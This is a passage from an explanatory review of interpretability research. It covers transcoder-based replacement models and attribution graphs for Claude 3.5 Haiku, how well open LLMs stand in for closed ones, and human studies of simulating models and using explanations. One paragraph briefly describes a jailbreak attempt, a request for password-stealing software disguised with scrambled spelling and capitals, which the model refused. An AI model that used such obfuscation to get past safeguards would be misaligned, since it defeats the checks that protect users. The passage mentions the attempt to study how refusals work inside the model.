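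The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

The strictest test is to replace every MLP at once and compare the most likely next token from this "replacement model" with the original's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the rate on all text could be higher. Fifty percent is far better than chance with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. But if the replacement had an independent 50 percent chance of matching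 each token, it would reproduce ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The replacement also kept the original attention layers, which made agreement easier. The two models disagree partly because errors compound. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

### Adding the errors back

Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and position. They then hold the attention patterns and factors fixed and add the recorded differences as constants. The resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the same output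 as the original for that prompt.

It would do so no matter how poor the transcoder was, because the error terms absorb everything the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Similarly, the mail administrator could bring her rules to 100 percent fidelity by adding a list of her eight errors, but the list wouldn't help her with the next message.

The constants can even make the replacement less accurate when a researcher intervenes on the model. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features supply 4.4, so the error term is 0.6. The researcher then suppresses a feature in an earlier layer. The number falls to 3.0 in the original model, and the features' estimate falls to 3.5. Adding the constant raises that estimate to 4.1, which is further from the correct value of 3.0.

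The useful test of a local replacement model is therefore whether it predicts the effects of changes. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as arrows in an "attribution graph". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

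They then tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs could not have predicted this, because it has no part that corresponds to Texas.

In a test with the sum 36 + 59, the predictions were only partly right. The graph showed one group of features computing the last digit of the answer and another its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92. Only the last digit changed, as predicted, but the answer was 91.

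In a broader test, the researchers made the same internal changes in the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The largest transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they were the best at reproducing normal activity. Some of the agreement in experiments on features is automatic because, with attention frozen, fixed weights largely determine the direct effect of one feature on another. The meaningful test is whether the indirect effects match.

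### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as success cases. The local replacement model matched the original model's output on the other prompts too, so this fraction does not measure fidelity.

One common cause of failure is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one, but not why Haiku attends to the earlier one. Presumably it does so because that word followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that a feature marks B as correct, but not how Haiku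 recognises 1945 as the right year.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because some features suppress others that promote declining to answer. The researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find the suppressed features.

### Later replacement models

Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs for models with downloadable weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other groups have since reported higher scores, but most of these scores measure something else. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a graph traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather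 than to error terms. Completeness also gives partial credit for paths that are only partly explained. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. A high score on either measure doesn't show that the replacement model would choose the right token without its error terms.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares next tokens and reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But it used only 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task. Those prompts may have been much easier to match than varied text with confident predictions excluded. The figure would also mean little if the replacement kept its error terms.

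*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely the transcoder matches each MLP) from replacement (how closely the whole altered model matches the original). It notes that earlier researchers preferred transcoders to another kind of component partly because transcoders gave better replacement at similar reconstruction error. So two surrogates can match each part equally well and still differ in how well the whole model matches the original. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives a figure of about 50 percent for full replacement on varied text.

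### One LLM in place of another

Replacement models require access to the target's internals. Most users of commercial LLMs reach them through an API, which accepts text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outside researchers often study an open model instead and hope that the results apply to the closed one. The open model may be just as complicated, so it is a surrogate only in the sense that it stands in for the closed one.

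Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this hope on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from a larger collection called BoolQ, each about a short passage. For every question they computed a model's log-odds,

log P(yes) − log P(no),

which are positive when the model favours "yes" and larger when it is more confident. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, so its log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. If the two become equally likely when a sentence is missing, the log-odds fall to zero, and the sentence's "attribution" is 2.1.

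They compared models at three levels:

- **Prediction:** whether two models' log-odds rise and fall together across the questions.
- **Attribution:** whether deleting the same sentences changes their log-odds in the same way.
- **Internal activity:** whether their attention patterns match, and whether a deletion changes their internal representations by similar amounts and in similar directions. They could compare this only among five open models.

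The score is r², the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the variation in one model's log-odds a straight-line formula can predict from the other's, not how often the models give the same answer. A model whose log-odds are always double another's therefore gets a perfect score.

Over all pairs of models, the median was 0.718 for prediction and 0.451 for attribution. The closest pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.956 and 0.826. Between open and closed models, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. It looks as if models agree on the answer more than on the evidence for it, but this depends on which questions one counts:

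| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The prediction score for all questions is high largely because most models can tell questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". Suppose half the questions are of each kind, and two models have average log-odds of +5 on the "yes" questions and −5 on the "no" questions, varying independently around those averages by about 2. Their r² is 0.74 over all questions but zero within each kind. Attributions avoid this effect because each compares a question with an altered copy of itself. Chlenski and colleagues treat the last two rows as a diagnostic rather than a main result because keeping only the questions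 that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds.

When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attribution fell to 0.168, while prediction stayed at 0.719. An open model can therefore be a poor guide to which words matter to a closed model, even when it identifies the important sentences fairly well.

Similar internal activity was an even less reliable sign that two models relied on the same evidence. The open models spread their attention over the sentences in much the same way, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another's attributions (0.002), so matching attention maps are not good grounds for concluding that two models used the same evidence. Part of the reason may be that attention is a poor guide to what drives the output even within one model, which researchers have debated for years. Deleting a sentence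 also changed the models' internal representations by similar amounts (0.843), but there was little agreement on how far those changes pointed towards "yes" or "no" (0.201).

These medians also don't show how results differed between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for chance and 63 percent for a simple method that counts shared words. On the other prompts, it succeeded 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the prompts where Qwen was a reliable guide to GPT-4o.

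The study covers tasks with a few fixed answers, but most people use LLMs to write longer text. It also excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return no probabilities. An outsider checking a surrogate for one of those models would need another measure, such as how often the answer changes when the question is asked again without one of its sentences.

### Surrogates that fail on unfamiliar inputs

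BoolQ questions are all of one kind, and a surrogate that does well on one kind of input may fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using transformers small enough to test thoroughly. They trained two-layer networks to predict the right closing bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested at most ten deep. After "([{}", for example, the right closing bracket is "]".

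The network finds the matching opening bracket by using attention to compare a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with a list at each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists with two common methods for making such networks readable. One keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most, and the other replaces each list with the nearest of a small number of typical lists. They used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions and typical lists, then ran each simplified network and compared its predictions with the original's.

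With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it, so someone who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated the original. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed on new arrangements.

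Another simplification made the network attend only to the single best-matching position. It would have led an analyst to the opposite mistake, overestimating the original network. The simplified network was faithful to the original on new arrangements, so tests on those would not have revealed the problem. But on nesting deeper than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

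Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that they trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as low as 61 percent on the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

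Basing the simplification on a wider range of inputs might narrow the gaps but may not close them, because a distinction that accounts for little of the variation in the network's activity can still determine what the network does in an unfamiliar case. The experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the sizes of the gaps don't apply to commercial LLMs.

Later work on replacement models had the same problem in a much larger system. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on a broad range of text and made them match every layer, partly to avoid this problem. They gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node over the scrambled text was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Safety auditors particularly want to understand such prompts,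 which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

The component with the largest gap in the Java networks seems to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, as Haiku does with "Aunt Sally". Ameisen and colleagues do not simplify attention, so they avoid the errors this would cause, but they also leave the copying unexplained.

### A surrogate with 30 million parts

The replacement model for Haiku is too large for anyone to hold in their head. Reading the labels of its 30 million features, at ten seconds each, would take nine and a half years without a break. But only a few hundred features are active at any token, much as each case follows only one path through a large decision tree.

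Even a short prompt can produce a graph of active features with millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58.

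Larger transcoders reproduce the original model better, but their features tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all twelve of a set of prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found none, because different features promoted the word in different contexts. The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, the researchers found that a feature they had thought responded to any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

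To make the result readable, the researchers group related features by hand and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes, such as the one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A person can easily remember this diagram and use it to predict what would happen if California replaced Texas. But Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. The 50 percent agreement therefore applies to the full replacement model, not to the diagrams. Testing how well the diagrams work as surrogates would require showing them to people and asking them to predict what Haiku does with new prompts.

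## Experiments in which people work through simple models

A diagram of how Haiku works can fail because it describes Haiku inaccurately or because the reader misuses it. To study the second problem alone, researchers give people a simple model, so any wrong prediction they make must be their own mistake. Most work on interpretable models assumes that people who can read a model can also use it, and these experiments test that assumption.

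### Tables, trees and rules

A bank can write the same loan policy as a table, a tree or a set of rules. A table has a column for each combination of conditions, and a tree tests one condition at a time. All the formats give the same decision for every applicant, so any difference in how well people use them comes from the format.

In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared formats for simple models, including decision tables, in a credit-scoring setting. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who solved problems with decision tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and that users voted tables the easiest to use. Tables may not be best for every task, though. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 study in which users preferred trees to tables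 for games.

Small differences in what readers must do to follow a format can greatly affect how well they describe a model. To apply a rule in a rule list, a reader has to check that none of the earlier rules applies, while each rule in a decision set can be read on its own. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people were given a model in one of these formats and wrote descriptions of what it does. People given decision sets were three times as accurate as those given rule lists, and they needed less time and fewer words.

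### Longer rules and new terms

Lage and colleagues studied what makes one decision set harder to use than another. They wrote rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each rule gave some conditions, such as rainy weather and a grumpy alien, and the kinds of food that would suit the alien under those conditions. A parallel version matched symptoms to drugs. The rules stayed on the screen while participants answered three kinds of question. They chose a meal for the alien (a forward simulation), checked a suggested meal, or judged whether changing one condition would change the verdict on a meal (a counterfactual simulation).

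The table gives the average number of seconds that each change to the rules added, among people who answered correctly:

| Change | Food | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's answer | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Leaving new concepts inside the rules instead of defining them separately | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| Repeating each condition once more | 0.9 | 1.9 |

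Only the two effects involving new concepts were statistically significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in one version, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds about nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer over hard questions. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. A nurse with ten seconds per patient might therefore make mistakes with rules that these participants used correctly. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded may have been rushing to collect their payment, but the accuracy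 figures still apply only to people who had shown they could use such rules.

Separate definitions slowed participants down, perhaps because people had to look in two places. The researchers had expected definitions to help, since they break a long rule into shorter pieces. Each question was also about a different alien, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning a term. Defining "high-risk applicant" once could well save time in an office where everyone uses the term every day. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of this study, also found that separate definitions increased response times and that changes to the rules had little effect on accuracy.

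Counterfactual questions were harder than forward ones. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, and in the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter or less of the odds for forward questions. Someone who gets 95 percent of forward questions right would then get about 80 percent of counterfactual ones right. Lage and colleagues think that participants first worked out the original answer and then reasoned about the change. If so, they did not have a ready sense of how changes affect the output, even with the rules in front of them.

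### Doing the model's arithmetic

Rules require looking things up, but many supposedly interpretable models also require calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 online participants to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and reported making a full effort. A logistic regression calculates a total from a linear formula, then converts it into a number between 0 and 1. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition.

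They then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new answer. They could look at their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Someone guessing would get each task right half the time, and both tasks right a quarter of the time.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
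| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The order of the scores matches the common belief that trees and linear formulas are easier to interpret than neural networks. On the changed input, participants did no better than chance with the network. But the scores are low even for the models that people call interpretable. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed, only about 54 percent of participants worked out the tree's answer to the original input, while 27 percent worked out the regression's and 20 percent the network's.

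On the second question, about changed inputs, 38 percent of participants answered wrongly, while guessing would have got half wrong. This casts some doubt on the claim that linear models are easy to predict because the same change in an input always has the same effect. Someone who knows this can answer the question by multiplying the change by the input's weight and adding the result to the old total.

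The worksheet may be part of the reason. Its last step had participants raise 2.7 to a power, add 1, divide 1 by the result and check whether the answer was greater than 0.5. The instructions suggested using a search engine as a calculator. The answer is greater than 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who understood the formula could have skipped this step. A participant could follow the instructions correctly, and so pass Lipton's strict test of simulatability, without noticing that only the sign of the total matters.

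Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model on a given input. In one of their trees, an input that passed through five questions took 17 operations and one that passed through ten took 32. They had predicted that more operations would mean slower and less accurate answers. Participants did take longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend within either of the other two kinds of model.

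Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. Only networks needed that many, so the cause could be the type of model rather than the number of operations. The inputs were also labeled only with letters and had values such as −85. If the labels had been "age" or "income", a participant might have noticed an absurd result and checked the arithmetic.

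### Learning a rule from a machine

People working through a model on a worksheet need to remember very little, but Muggleton and colleagues wanted to know what people learn from a model. They used a standard for "ultra-strong" machine learning that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. To meet it, a machine must teach people what it has learned, and those people must then do better than people who studied only the training data.

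To test this, Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which members of the group classify new cases after studying the program briefly. They compare it to the reading tests that schools give to children. One of their examples is a short program in logic:

- p(X, Y) is true if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) are true for some Z.
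- p1(X, Y) is true if X is the father of Y or the mother of Y.
- John is the father of Mary, and Mary is the mother of Harry.

The question is whether p(John, Harry) is true. It is, because p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". A reader who notices this can use a concept they already have instead of continuing to work through the symbols. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehensibility depends on both a program's complexity and whether it contains such unnamed concepts.

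In the second experiment, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly when given the definition that a learning program had found. The program therefore met Michie's standard for that concept. The result also shows that people can easily use some rules that they struggle to discover, so a simple surrogate may exist even when people fail to predict a system from experience.

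Teaching people a machine's rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measure an explanation's effect as the accuracy of people who learned with it minus the accuracy of people who learned without it, and call the explanation harmful if the difference is negative. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses so that people could not rely on experience. Players take turns to occupy nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource.

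A learning program produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. To win in one move, the player completes a set of three territories. The other two rules use pairs, where a pair is two territories of a set whose third is still free. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one of the two pairs. To win in three moves, the player makes exactly one pair, chosen so that the two-move rule applies after the opponent blocks it.

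The main comparison involved two groups of 29 online participants. Both groups answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions where they were shown the correct answers, and then answered 15 more questions. During practice, one group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of why each move was right or wrong. It did not have these explanations in the final test. The explanations made no clear difference on positions that players could win in one move, and improved performance on those they could win in two (p = 0.028). On positions that took three moves to win, the group that received explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

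This is good evidence that an accurate explanation can do harm, but not of how often it does. Ai and colleagues kept only people with middling scores on the first questions. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a student sample had only nine people in the main analysis, too few to draw a conclusion.

The proposed explanation is a "cognitive window" with two limits. One is on how many possible rules a learner would have to search through. For a program of n clauses, Ai and colleagues estimate this number as

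mⁿ p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, four clauses give about a million possibilities and seven give about 34 billion. The three-move rule has seven clauses. The other limit is that following the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails here, since applying it means looking for a winning move, which players would do anyway.

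Ai and colleagues set the first limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students, based on how much of the three-move strategy people in the same study could put into words. The harm on the three-move rule therefore fits the theory but does not independently test it. Among online participants who had received explanations, only two of 37 written descriptions of two-move strategies met the researchers' standard, and nobody in any group adequately described a three-move strategy. Ai and colleagues suggested teaching complicated rules in smaller parts, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends their measure to the order in which people learn concepts.

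### Predicting a model, following it and noticing its mistakes

People usually want to predict a model so that they can use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether one leads to the other in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. The simpler model was

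price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A larger model kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, for each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only which features the model used. A control group had no model. The researchers chose nearly all the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price. For those apartments, the four groups with a model got the same advice and differed only in how the model looked.

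After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the smallest errors. The published test statistics imply that their errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than those of the other groups, and about 1.0 smaller in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights made the largest errors, even compared with people who saw no weights and had to learn from examples.

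In a pilot study, people who saw the two-feature model had also started to use it in their own judgments. Their first estimates for a new apartment were closer to the model's prediction than other people's, even before they had seen it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned how much the model added to the price for each bathroom and square foot. If so, they had acquired a mental model that copied the target.

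This understanding did not make people follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, people given a model with two visible weights made final estimates about as far from its prediction as people given a model with eight hidden weights did (p = 0.5). The second experiment had the same result.

A third experiment measured the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the model's, as a share of the distance between the two estimates. A person who first says $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants who had a model did much better than the control group in the first two experiments, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

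**Noticing its mistakes.** The models add $350,000 for every bathroom, even when an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the simple model predicts a price of about $1.5 million. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

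The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people had estimated every price themselves before they saw a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on display had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse, by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. With the warning, the difference vanished for the apartment described above. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, any remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

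Predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes require different knowledge. Someone who has learned the two weights perfectly will predict $1.5 million, just as the model does, and needs to know something about apartments to see that the figure is absurd. The weights can still help people find mistakes. The researchers used them to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. But they had time and were looking for flaws, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

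### How large is too large

Designers have long looked for a maximum size for models. Ai and colleagues describe an early program for chess endgames that allowed no more than about seven clauses per definition, in line with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. But one item can contain more information than another. In Lage and colleagues' example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced player might similarly remember the seven clauses of the three-move rule as far fewer items.

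The limit also depends on whether people can see the model while they use it. Lage and colleagues' participants used ten lines of rules on a screen without a measurable loss of accuracy, while Ai and colleagues' online participants could describe only about two clauses afterwards. A tree that works well as a poster on a clinic wall may therefore be too large to teach. Even a model that people can see may be too large, as the one with eight weights was in the apartment study. These figures count different things, so they don't combine into a single threshold, but they suggest that most models in use are far too large for people to simulate.

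Experts' view that a type of model is readable is therefore a weak guide to how well people will use it. Slack and colleagues' results support the usual ranking of trees, linear formulas and networks, though their models also differed in size and layout. In the apartment study, both models were linear, yet the groups shown their weights made the best and the worst predictions. People's own sense of how well they understand a model may also be unreliable. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers, reports that explanations make people feel they understand a model better but have mixed effects on tests of their understanding.

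Most of this evidence comes from online workers who spent an hour or less on unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars. A loan officer who applies the same ten rules every day will come to know them far better than a participant who was shown a new alien with each question. She may also stop reading them carefully, which a one-hour experiment is unlikely to detect.

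## Experiments in which people predict complex systems

A person can work through a decision tree or a price formula by hand, but not a network with millions of weights. To test whether people can predict such a network's outputs, researchers show them examples, often with explanations from a method such as LIME, and then ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs. Explanations that give people a useful surrogate should improve their predictions. But people can also predict well for other reasons, so a careless test can overstate how much the explanations helped.

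### What a fair test requires

Suppose the company with the spam filter buys a tool that highlights the words behind each verdict. An employee studies 20 highlighted messages, predicts the filter's verdicts on 100 others and gets 85 right. He might have done as well without the highlights, so the company has to compare his score with a baseline, either the scores of people who studied the same 20 messages without highlights or his own score from before he saw them.

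He may also have ignored the filter. If he can recognise spam almost perfectly and the filter is right about 90 percent of messages, he will agree with it about 90 percent of the time just by sorting the mail himself. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test messages so that the filter is right on only half of them. Someone who always knows the correct answer will then agree with the filter only half the time.

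An explanation can also reveal the answer. If a test message has the words "free" and "winner" highlighted, the employee can guess that the filter blocked it, even if he has learned nothing that would help him with an unmarked message. LIME can reveal even more because it produces a predicted probability for the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite three earlier studies in which people predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described. In their own forward test, people see explanations only for the examples they study beforehand. In their counterfactual test, people can still see the explanation of the original input while they predict the output for a changed one.

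Some researchers still show participants explanations of the test items themselves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, gave participants explanations of a text classifier's outputs and asked them to infer those outputs. On beer reviews, accuracy was 81 percent without explanations, 98 percent with the paper's own method, and between 83 and 97 percent with three rival methods. These scores show that readers can tell from an explanation what the classifier decided, but not whether they could predict its decision on a review without one.

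Hase and Bansal add that people should have to answer every question. If they can skip the difficult ones, an explanation that covers only a few cases will seem better than it is.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal believed that theirs were the first tests to meet all these conditions. They tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. One target was a neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

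- **LIME** listed five words or personal details with their weights in a linear formula.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as "the review contains this word", under which the network nearly always gives the same output.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar case from a small stored set, along with the features that made it similar. This method is itself a network that classifies by similarity, so it explains its own outputs and not those of another network.
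- **Decision Boundary** changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its correct label and the network's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation and then with one. Half the alterations changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50 percent.

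The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added. The first two columns divide the predictions by type of data, and the last two divide the same predictions by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
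| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the income data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so the evidence for either method is modest. The evidence against the others is also weak, because the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way and a real gain of five points could go undetected. The students also made every prediction twice, always with the explanations second, so practice may account for part of any gain.

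Local surrogates can fail to show how changing an input will affect the output. In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The students had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it rated as negative. Only seven of 13 answers were right after the students had read the explanations. Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive, which did not apply to a review without that word. LIME gave each of the five words in its explanation a weight below 0.04 and put nearly all the positive score into the formula's constant term, so it gave no sign that changing three of those words would flip the output.

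The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, although Composite had raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal compared each rating with whether the student's prediction was right. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Ratings may be related to usefulness, but these ratings did not reliably indicate it.

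### Editing the input

Some of the students said that during the tests they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a better chance to learn by letting them experiment on the target. The targets were two models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 60 percent of the time. A linear model with a weight for each word was right on 88 percent of reviews, and a version of the language model BERT was right on 90 percent.

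Each of the 173 online participants spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test after every two training reviews. For each review, they first guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that verdict, and if possible to flip it, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff. The verdict and the model's confidence updated as they typed. During training, but not in the tests, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method had scored as important.

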